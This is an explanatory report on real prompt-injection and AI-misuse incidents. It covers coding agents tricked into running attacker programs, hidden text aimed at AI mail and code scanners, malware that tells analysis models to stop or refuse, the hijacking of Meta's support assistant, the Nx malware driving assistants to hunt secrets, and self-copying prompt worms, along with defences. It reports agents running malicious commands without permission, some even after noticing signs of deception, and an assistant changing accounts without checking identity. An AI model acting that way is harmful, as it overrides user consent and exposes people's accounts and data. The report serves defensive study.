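Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products (Willison, 2025). He argues that the danger arises whenever a system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker and has some way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft's link filter and list of approved sites were meant to stop data from getting out, but each had a gap.

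### Coding agents that ran the attacker's program

A coding agent is an assistant that writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. Asking permission for every command slows it down, so Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer modes in which commands that a classifier labels safe run without the developer's permission. Two demonstrations from the summer of 2026 show how an attacker can make a harmful command look safe.

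The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the AI industry, published the first on 8 July. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov took a copy of geopy, a public code library for looking up locations, and added a program that an attacker could use to run commands on the computer. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents ran the program without asking the user.

The agents had reasons to think the attacker's program was harmless. The library's documentation recommended a script for finding security problems, as a real project's documentation might. The script mentioned several well-known checking tools, but it also launched the attacker's program. Next to that program was the readable source code of a harmless security checker with the same name. Claude Code often inspects a program before running it, so Khlaaf and Milanov had copied pieces of text from this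 source code into the program. When Claude Code inspected the program, it found the matching text and concluded that the source code was the program's. Running the script then seemed to be part of the security test.

The documentation contained no instruction that looked harmful to the agent. The AI Now Institute contrasts this with a cruder attempt in May 2026, when the maintainer of the testing tool jqwik planted an instruction for coding agents to delete the tool's tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, though some other agents did not.

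In some runs, the agents found evidence of the deception and ran the program anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files were not part of the original library, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match its supposed source. A model that spotted such clues more often would still be vulnerable unless it also treated them as a reason to stop.

Khlaaf and Milanov report that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. They designed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The optimised strings in the previous section transferred much less reliably between language models. A plausible story may transfer better because it relies on conventions that every coding model has learned, such as reading a project's documentation before testing it.

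The second demonstration comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's software failed to start and showed an error message with a command to fix the problem. Claude Code ran the command as a routine repair. The command started a setup script, which fetched text from the internet's address directory and executed it. This gave the attacker control of the developer's account on that machine.

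None of the project's files contained the harmful commands, so neither a scanner nor a human reviewer could have found them there. Claude Code did not see them either, and judged only that the error was ordinary and the suggested fix reasonable. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including anything it downloads.

A human developer could easily have made the same mistake, since running a stranger's setup script has always been risky. The mistake the AI Now Institute reported is harder to excuse, because the user had asked the agent to look for security problems.

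It is not always clear whether such behaviour counts as a flaw. The AI Now Institute says its attack falls outside the security disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI, though it informed both companies. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises a paper in which the security firm NCC Group tries to distinguish what vendors intend from real vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released mitigations for flaws in their coding agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, and changed what its agent trusts when running without a person present.

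### Text aimed at mail and code scanners

Organisations also use language models to screen mail and software, and those models have to read whatever attackers send. In September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice carried hidden text telling any language model to classify the message as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. A scanner that obeyed would act as an executor by letting the message through.

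Most attempts to fool mail scanners seem to be less direct. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott describe two phishing emails that Sublime Security's email security product caught. One, a fake warning about cloud storage, contained invisible text from a genuine Adidas newsletter. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and contained a passage of fiction in almost the same colour as the background. Wescott said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* that the senders seemed to be testing what they could get away with.

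Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but the hidden text contains no instructions. It is more like the innocent words spammers were adding in 2002. An attacker who adds it blindly gets nothing from the scanner. Bertiger and Wescott say that the kind of injection that makes headlines accounts for less than 1% of what they see.

Microsoft (2026) also looked for hidden instructions in email by searching for a range of invisible characters that can carry text which a model reads and a person does not. An early version of the search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After correcting this, Microsoft found finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters rather than to instruct a model, with a sharp rise on 9 February 2026.

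Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a more elaborate attempt, a password-stealing email with a passage that posed as data from the user's browser. Part of the passage was in the first person, as though an AI had already begun its analysis, apparently so that the scanner would mistake it for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. Sublime's product flagged this email too. A security company can only write about the attacks it has noticed, so these reports are weak evidence of how often such text works.

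In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found a script that contained thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. To measure the effect of such comments, Cloudflare (2026) inserted similar ones into 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven language models to judge them, in 18,400 queries.

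The effect depended on the model. With 20 comments, one cheap model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while another's rose from 65% to 75%. Averaged over the seven models, the rate barely changed with 20 comments, going from 68% to 67%, but rose to 75% with 1,000.

Cloudflare also reports a "bypass zone". When comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected only 53.3% of the scripts, compared with 67.3% when there were no comments. But a given number of comments is a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files anyway:

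| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected with no comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

File size probably explains much of the "bypass zone". Among the largest scripts, burying the harmful code in megabytes of ordinary code had already cut detection to 17.6%, and 20 comments lowered it by only about 5 percentage points more. The test also included no harmless scripts, so a higher detection rate may partly mean that a model was more likely to label any script malicious.

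### Text that stops the analysis

Malware authors have tried the same approach on the models that analysts use to examine suspicious programs. The first known example appeared in June 2025, in an unfinished program that its author called Skynet. It contained a message telling the model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored the message and continued the analysis.

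A year later, attackers were trying to stop the analysis altogether. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac spyware that SentinelLABS links with high confidence to North Korea. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages, formatted like text that an analysis tool might send to its model. They report expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures, and are meant to make the model treat its session as broken and stop. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works. None of the conventional engines on VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service, detected the spyware at the time, but the fake messages can't be the reason, because those engines don't read text as a language model does.

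Malware known as Hades, also from June 2026, is designed to make the model refuse to analyse it. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that its code begins with a request for help in making biological and nuclear weapons. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quotes an analysis which points out that the request is in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. A model that reads the file from the top may refuse before it reaches the malicious code. The security company Socket, which analysed Hades, said that ordinary detection methods still work and that the trick mainly threatens systems that rely on a language model as the first check.

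None of these reports shows that the text got malware past a working defence. A refusal helps the attacker only if the system then lets the file through or the delay is useful, and a cautious system would hold any file that had not received a verdict. Cloudflare saw some signs of the same problem in its tests, where 1,000 comments in a script caused some leading models to return garbled answers or refuse. It warned that an automated system waiting for a clear verdict might then fail to block the script.

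Defenders can also use refusals. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tested short pieces of text meant to make an attacker's AI agent stop. Tracebit, which sells decoys such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when someone reads them, hid the text inside one. The agents started with the login of a user with few permissions and broke into an Amazon cloud account built for the test, which had about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths.

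Tracebit scored 152 runs with five models:

| Result | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Average attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Text on sensitive biological subjects worked best against Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. For three Chinese models, Tracebit used topics that are politically sensitive in China. The least affected, Kimi K2.6, completed an attack path in 22% of runs with the decoy, compared with 80% without it. Agents sometimes finished a minor attack before they found the decoy, but every run that completed an attack path also set off the alarm.

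The effect is large, but the test probably overstates how well the method works. Tracebit compared accounts with the decoy to accounts without one, so the figures don't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy itself. Tracebit also chose the texts by trying many candidates on agents and keeping those that worked. The agents did not know about the defence, and an attacker who did could filter out such text before the model read it. Tracebit did not test OpenAI's models or models modified to remove their refusals. The Chinese models ran on Chinese providers' services, but an attacker could run an open model privately and avoid any filter the provider applies.

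### Meta's support assistant

In late May 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. They asked the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account, then used that address to reset the password. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions spread on the messaging service Telegram from 31 May, along with a video in which pro-Iranian hackers claimed to show the method.

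The attackers needed neither malware nor access to the victim's email, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that they could request password resets even on accounts with two-factor authentication, though a reset request alone does not get past the second factor. CPO Magazine quotes Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, as saying that someone changed her password without her knowledge and that the app repeatedly logged her out. Nobody outside Meta seems to know how many accounts the attackers took. Meta said it had fixed the flaw, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports takeovers a day after that announcement.

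This was a real attack with victims. The attacker was the assistant's user and asked openly, without hiding instructions in a document, so the attack does not fit the definition of indirect prompt injection. It does fit the executor role, because the assistant changed an account that the attacker had no right to change.

It also shows why a better detector of hidden instructions would not be enough. A request to add an email address is normal when it comes from the account's owner. The Next Web reports that the assistant did not verify who was asking. Better training might make a model verify identity more reliably, but the surer remedy is for the software that changes the address to require proof of ownership, regardless of the model's output.

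### Relying on permissions instead of judgement

Several designs apply the same principle to assistants that read untrusted text. They assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the claims handler asks an assistant built this way to send Mrs Patel the summary from her claim file:

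1. One model sees only the handler's request and writes a short program that finds the summary, finds Mrs Patel's address and sends the email.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the summary and the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before it sends the email, the software checks the insurer's rules, such as a rule that addresses must come from the customer database.

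A planted instruction to send another customer's file cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without access to the attachment. The instruction might still cause the second model to return the attacker's address. But the software records that this address came from an attachment, so it blocks the email or asks the handler whether to send it.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with security guarantees, while an assistant without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

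A detector costs less but gives no such guarantee. When AgentDojo's developers introduced the test in 2024, their attacks succeeded against the best assistants in just under 25% of cases, and in 8% after they added a detector. As with adversarial training, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

CaMeL has difficulty when the right plan depends on what a document contains. If the handler asks the assistant to "do what Mrs Patel's email asks", the first model can't write the program without reading the email. In 2025, Microsoft researchers proposed a more flexible design, FIDES, which lets the model plan one step at a time but tracks whether it has read untrusted text and blocks risky actions if it has. In both designs, someone has to write the rules. If the rules are too strict, the software will keep asking for approval, and users may start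 to approve requests without reading them.

Meta had published a simpler rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Under this rule, an assistant working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: to read untrusted input, to reach sensitive systems or data, and to change things or communicate externally. The support assistant that attackers exploited seven months later appears to have had all three.

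How much these designs help depends on the attack. A rule against putting private data in web addresses would have stopped EchoLeak even after Copilot had followed the instructions. Coding agents are harder to protect because developers often want them to run other people's code. The AI Now Institute recommends that agents able to run code never read untrusted data, but this would also stop them from testing public libraries the way its demonstration did. A less drastic option is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, that contains no passwords or other secrets. The AI Now Institute objects that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two in Claude Code's. However, its demonstration did not try to escape a sandbox, and an attacker would need a separate flaw to do so.

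Permissions can only limit the damage from a fooled scanner, because a scanner's verdict has to depend on the untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not stop a document from misleading a model about the document's contents. The organisation can ensure that a fooled scanner can do no more harm than giving a wrong verdict, and that no message gets through without a verdict. It can also give the scanner less of the attacker's text. Cloudflare recommends removing comments from code before a model reads it. A mail system could show the model only the words that the recipient would see, although the attacker wrote those too.

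## Assistants made to write, search and spread attacks

An attacker who takes over an employee's account or computer usually gets access to their AI assistant too, and could use it to write deceptive messages, search for things to steal or spread the attack to other people. Criminals have tried this kind of search on a large scale. Most evidence about using assistants to write deceptive messages or spread attacks comes from demonstrations.

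### Phishing in the victim's own style

Many of the checks that stop a stranger's phishing email do not apply to one sent from a colleague's real account, but the attacker still has to sound like the colleague and mention the right things. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could help an attacker do both.

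Bargury assumed that the attacker had already taken over someone's account. His tool used Copilot to find the people the victim wrote to most often and draft a message to each in the victim's style, including emojis. The attacker could then add a malicious link or attachment and send the messages. Bargury told WIRED that a hacker might spend days on one convincing email, while this method produced hundreds in a few minutes.

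That was an estimate, and the demonstration did not measure how many people would fall for the drafts. An attacker with access to the mailbox could also copy old messages into another language model and probably get similar results. Copilot saves the attacker that work, and the attacker's activity can look like the employee's own.

Microsoft told WIRED that the risk resembles other things an intruder can do after taking over an account. It has since fixed specific flaws, including EchoLeak, and lets administrators block Copilot from files with sensitivity labels they choose. These changes limit what an intruder can learn through Copilot but do little to stop the intruder from using it to draft emails in the account holder's style. Copilot can learn that style from ordinary emails, a feature many customers want. An organisation has more to gain from making accounts harder to steal and from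 confirming new bank details by phone.

Language models can also write prompts that get copies of themselves to drop their safety restrictions, as researchers at Scale AI reported in 2025.

### How the Nx packages were poisoned

The best-documented attempt to make victims' assistants search for secrets began on 26 August 2025. The attacker used Nx, a free tool for building software that developers install about 6 million times a week. They get it from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, describes how the attacker got in:

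1. *A careless check.* Outsiders can propose changes to Nx on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. An automatic check handled the title of each proposal unsafely, so commands hidden in a title would run.
2. *Too much permission.* The check ran with permission to change the project's files. The attacker used it to add an altered script and start the publishing process with that script.
3. *A stolen token.* The publishing process had access to Nx's npm token, a kind of password for releasing packages. The altered script sent the token to the attacker.
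4. *Infected releases.* The attacker used the token to publish infected versions directly to npm.

The Nx team had already removed the faulty check from the main version of the project. The team believes the attacker found it in an outdated branch, according to the official advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*.

*Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025) reports that the attacker released 19 infected versions of eight packages in just over two hours. Strumpflohner says the packages were live for four hours. According to the advisory, that is true of most of them, but two supporting packages stayed up until the next morning, nearly 12 hours after their release. Nx's genuine releases carried a signature showing where the team had built them. The infected versions had no signature, which alerted the team, but npm lets people install unsigned packages,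 so this did not protect anyone who had already downloaded one.

### What the malware did

The infected packages contained a script that ran as soon as a developer installed them. Some developers installed them unknowingly. At one company, an employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which fetched the update, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026).

The script collected GitHub and npm tokens and the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository, or project folder, and uploaded everything there in an encoding that anyone could reverse. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* adds that the script changed settings so that opening a new terminal window would shut down the computer.

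The script also checked for three coding assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission prompts turned off and told it to list files that might be worth stealing. The script itself then read and uploaded the files, according to Socket.

The assistants ran on the victims' computers with the victims' access permissions, and their use was charged to the victims' accounts. The malware could send them prompts directly, as if it were the user, so the attacker did not need to hide instructions in a document, as an indirect prompt injection does.

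### How much the assistants contributed

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* says the malware used the assistants "to do the heavy lifting". The security company Wiz reached a very different conclusion after collecting the leaked data from over a thousand victims. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes problems at every stage:

- *Many victims had no assistant.* About half had at least one of the three. Most of those had Claude, while about 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Some assistants did not work because the account had run out of credit or the login had failed.
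- *Some assistants refused.* Claude turned down almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.
- *Others looked in the wrong place.* Gemini's default settings confined it to certain folders, which stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, an assistant searched only Nx's own folder and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

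The assistants helped the attacker steal files in fewer than a quarter of cases. They produced more than 20,000 files from 225 users, but Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in them. The attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000 working secrets. If both counts cover the same victims, the assistants contributed less than 5% of those secrets. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the attacker used the earliest prompts to request wallet files.

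The malware's ordinary script stole the secrets that led to the most damage. The malware published secrets from more than 1,700 users, and each lost at least a GitHub token, because the malware needed one to create the repository. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens that Wiz examined still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the leaked data.

Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates a second wave to 28 August, when attackers used the stolen tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and found thousands more working credentials in the repositories. From 31 August, two further accounts published over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. By then GitHub had cancelled most of the stolen tokens, but about 5% still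 worked.

The attacker kept changing the prompt during the two hours of releases. McCarty, who is head of research at the security company Safety, found four versions and ran each of them with Gemini and Claude on an isolated Mac:

| What the prompt asked for | Success with Gemini | Success with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
| Text files, for a supposed security test | 50% | 100% |
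| Configuration and other text files | 0% | 20% |
| Configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are rough because McCarty ran some versions only a few times. A run also counted as successful if the assistant produced a list of files, whether or not the files contained secrets. One of Claude's lists had 181,071 entries, which would have done little to narrow the search. Wiz found that describing the search as a security test led to refusals in the real attack, but Claude accepted that version in all of McCarty's runs. Wiz's data is better evidence of what happened to the victims, but both sets of results show that the attacker could not rely on the assistants.

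McCarty thinks the attacker was testing the prompts on real victims. It is less clear why the attacker used assistants at all, since a short conventional program can search for file names. Wiz suggests that a plain-language request is more flexible and may escape security software that looks for known malicious code. But the attack then depends on whether the victim has a working assistant and how it responds.

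A newer assistant might do better, for example by reading the files and picking out the valuable ones. But the attacker's script was already running on the victim's computer and could open the same files, so an assistant that refused would protect only the secrets the script would not have found by itself.

### QUIETVAULT and the Amazon Q extension

Google calls the Nx malware QUIETVAULT. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists it among five pieces of malware with new AI features and says attackers have used it in real operations. It is the only one of the five that Google describes as using AI tools already installed on the victim's machine. The tracker does not mention Nx, so a reader could easily count QUIETVAULT and the Nx attack as two cases, but Google Cloud explicitly connects them.

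Google Cloud also describes an attack on one company, in which the malware stole an employee's GitHub token. A group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to search the company's GitHub projects for more credentials. These gave it access to a service account that could deploy software to the company's Amazon cloud, and it used that account to create a new administrator role. The group went from a stolen token to full control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours. It then copied files, shut down live servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. The malware had also tried to use an assistant to search the employee's computer, but Google Cloud does not say the assistant found anything the group used.

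The same report describes a case that could easily look like an attack through an assistant. In 2025, North Korean hackers persuaded a developer to download a supposed open-source project, and later stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency from the developer's employer. The developer opened the files in an AI-assisted code editor, and the malicious code inside eventually ran. Google Cloud does not say whether the assistant or the developer ran it.

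In July 2025 a hacker added code to the Amazon Q assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The code contained a prompt for the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a token used in building the extension had more access than it needed, which let the hacker change the public project. TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* dates the change to 13 July. Amazon then distributed the code to users in version 1.84.0.

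AWS said that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so no users were affected. The hacker told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". SC Media quotes the hacker as saying the wiper was defective by design. AWS and the hacker could both be right, since the syntax error may have been deliberate. AWS cancelled the token and released a clean version.

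The incident shows that an outsider could get a destructive prompt into an official release. The prompt never reached the model, so the incident did not test whether Amazon Q would have followed it.

### Malware that starts with the assistant

By 2026, some malware was using coding assistants to stay on infected computers. The main example is Mini Shai-Hulud, a family of worms (self-spreading programs) that includes the Hades variant from the previous section. Armor's *Your AI Coding Agents Aren't on Anyone's Inventory* reports more than 170 infected packages, some from well-known projects such as TanStack and Mistral AI. A separate wave on 19 May infected 317 packages in 22 minutes.

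Mini Shai-Hulud can find secrets without a model. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* says it checks more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file locations. A fixed list like this works the same way on every computer and avoids the risk that a model refuses to help. Google Cloud mentions a 2025 attack through npm packages that also used conventional software, TruffleHog, to search for credentials.

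The worm uses assistants to make sure that it runs again. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes two methods:

- *Start-up commands.* Some assistants let developers specify commands that run at the start of every session, for example to load the right tools. The worm adds a command that starts the malware and leaves the developer's own commands in place, so everything seems to work normally.
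- *Written rules.* Many assistants also read a file of standing instructions about a project. The worm adds an instruction to run the malware without telling the user.

Only the written rules depend on the language model following them, and Tenable gives no figures for how often a model did. A start-up command runs automatically before the model has anything to decide, so even a perfectly trained model could not refuse it. Backslash Security reports that the worm also adds a Visual Studio Code task that runs when someone opens an infected project, even without an assistant.

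Sonar calls this the first real supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) designed to persist through coding assistants. Sonar is a security vendor, and vendors compete to report new threats. Armor points out that deleting the infected package no longer removes the threat, because the worm has also written its start-up files into every project it could reach. Tenable recommends reviewing changes to an assistant's settings as carefully as changes to code, and preventing packages from running scripts during installation.

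Attackers seem increasingly interested in AI coding tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a criminal group called UNC6780 mainly targets AI environments and the packages they depend on, using malware called Dustmaker to steal credentials. Google's researchers also think developers who write software faster with assistants probably check other people's packages less carefully.

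### Prompts that copy themselves

In Mini Shai-Hulud, ordinary code copies the attack. A language model could also copy an attack if the planted instruction told it to repeat that instruction in whatever it wrote next. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). They called their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

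They built email assistants that retrieved old messages to help answer new ones. The text version of the worm starts like the attack on the claims handler in the previous section, with an instruction planted in an email. Here the assistant retrieves that email while drafting a reply to someone else. The model adds a copy of the instruction and private information from the retrieved messages to the reply. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle starts again.

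The worm spreads only if the system retrieves the message carrying it, the model obeys that message, and the reply contains a copy that still works. Cohen and colleagues tested it with Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, an open model that accepts pictures. They found that its success depended on how many messages the assistant retrieved, how the system compared messages, and how many times the instruction had already been copied. Another version hid the instruction in a picture and made the assistant forward the email as spam.

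The researchers did not release the worm on a real mail service, and their assistants sent messages without a person's approval. If a person reads each draft before sending it, the worm can spread only when that person sends a draft that contains it.

Later experiments used groups of agents that talk to each other. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari studied agents that share a job, such as one that reads documents and another that runs code. An instruction in a document could pass from agent to agent until it reached one with the tools to carry it out. This worked even when the agents did not share all their messages. Labelling messages from other agents helped considerably when the researchers combined it with other defences.

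Xiangming Gu, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents in *Agent Smith* (2024). They designed an adversarial picture to make the agents' shared model produce harmful replies. In each round the agents chatted in pairs, and one agent in each pair showed the other a picture from its memory. An agent that received the harmful picture could store it and later show it to another agent. All the agents used versions of the same open model, which made the attack much easier than it would be against a mixture of products.

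### When an infection grows

Whether such an attack grows depends on R, the average number of other assistants that each infected assistant infects. For an email worm, a simple estimate is

R = messages sent × chance of retrieval × chance that the model obeys and passes on a working copy

Suppose an infected assistant at the insurer writes to 20 people whose assistants are not yet infected. Each of their assistants has a 10% chance of retrieving the message and, if it does, a 40% chance of obeying it and sending on a working copy. Then R = 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the 40% chance rises to 60%, R becomes 1.2.

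The table starts with 100 infected assistants and shows how many new ones each generation adds:

| Generation | R = 0.8 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 5th | 33 | 249 |
| 10th | 11 | 619 |
| 20th | 1 | 3,834 |

With R at 0.8, the worm dies out after infecting about 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 assistants, including the original 100. With R at 1.2, it keeps growing until it starts to run out of new assistants to infect. Colleagues mostly write to the same people, so that could happen quickly within one company.

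Even a detector that blocks only half of all attempts would cut R from 1.2 to 0.6 and stop this worm from growing. To stop a worm from growing, a detector has to block more than 1 − 1/R of the attempts, which is about 17% when R is 1.2 but 95% when R is 20. In a later version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues report a detector that caught every copy of the worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Someone who gets 100 emails a day would see one or two false alarms daily. The detector may also do worse against an attacker who knows how it works.

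*Agent Smith* uses the same principle for agents that can recover. Let β be the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy one by showing it a picture, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in any round. Only one agent in each pair shows a picture, so early on an infected agent infects β/2 others per round on average. It stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds, which gives

R = (β/2) × (1/γ) = β / (2γ)

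The infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. If β is 0.8, for example, at least 40% of infected agents must recover each round. A defence can therefore work by clearing harmful material from the agents' memories, even if it cannot stop them from receiving it.

### Spread outside the laboratory

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of a self-copying prompt spreading among real organisations' assistants. One likely reason is that many email assistants write drafts but leave the user to send them. Organisations also use different products, and a prompt that works on one may fail on another. The prompt may also stop working as it is copied. If each new copy has a 90% chance of working, the chance that ten in a row will work is only about 35%.

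Mini Shai-Hulud comes closest. Its written rules can cause a developer's assistant to run the worm, which can then put the same rules into other projects, where other developers' assistants will read them. The worm's code, rather than the model, makes the copies, and it uses stolen GitHub tokens to reach the other projects, according to Tenable. The copies are exact, and one stolen login can give access to many projects at once. All 317 packages in the May wave came from projects that one hijacked npm account controlled.

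## Why a single harmful input is hard to recognise

An organisation can try to stop the attacks described so far with a detector, a program that examines each input and flags the ones it judges harmful. Most detectors are machine-learning models themselves. The argument that they will fail against a determined attacker combines four premises:

- People see nothing wrong with the harmful input.
- The model that misjudges it shows no sign of error.
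- A second model has the same weaknesses as the first.
- The attacker can test the input on the detector before using it.

None of these applies to every attack. The last is the most damaging when it applies, because an attacker who can see a detector's answers can use them to guide the attack, as with any other target model.

### What people notice

People miss small changes to photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked detectors for adversarial pictures. They judged the altered CIFAR-10 pictures indistinguishable from the originals, even when the attack had to fool both the classifier and a detector. Handwritten digits were harder to alter unnoticed, and two of the detectors forced changes large enough that people could begin to see them.

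Many other attacks are obvious to anyone who looks, such as the game text in the Cylance bypass or the Skynet malware's message to the model. But nobody reads the text inside every file an antivirus product scans.

People sometimes miss a harmful input because it isn't shown to them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect prompt injections, gives the example of an instruction in an HTML comment, a part of a web page's code that the browser does not display. Asking a person to approve the page helps only if the review screen shows everything the assistant will read. Better software can show the hidden text, but people still won't have time to read it all.

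### What the model gives away

A classifier has to give every input one of its labels, and an attacker can keep altering an input until the classifier is confident in the wrong one. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied therefore ignored the classifier's confidence and measured how closely the network's internal representation of a picture matched those of training pictures with the same label. This did not work at all on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial example looked more typical by this measure than the original picture in 80% of cases.

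Another, more successful detector looked for signs of error that a single answer did not reveal. It ran the same picture through the network many times, switching off different parts of the network at random, and flagged the picture if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 75% on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it.

### Ten detectors from 2017

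Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, and others used statistical tests, blurring or randomness. The researchers considered three attackers: one who did not know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but had to train a substitute for it.

The table shows three of the detectors. The crude attacks include the fast gradient sign method. The last column shows how much larger the average change to a picture had to be when the attacker knew about the detector.

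| Detector | Pictures | Crude attacks caught | Strong attack caught, attacker unaware | Extra change needed by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label for adversarial examples | Digits | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | 10% |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81% | 34% |
| Repeated answers with parts switched off | Digits | 96% | 75% | 80% |

The second network also flagged 28% of unaltered pictures when it was tested against the strong attack. It would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on crude attacks.

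"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017) tested ten detectors and found that an attacker who knew how they worked could get past all of them. Five made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images. The most effective one ran each input through a randomised classifier several times and checked whether the answers agreed. It forced the attacker to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as without a detector, but the changes were still invisible.

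One detector appeared to work on pictures of digits because ordinary ones almost always have a completely black border, and the attack left faint marks there. That difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border.

The study also supports the premise that models share weaknesses, at least when they are trained in similar ways. When the attacker built adversarial examples on a substitute model trained on different pictures, 98% also fooled the version with the extra label. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective.

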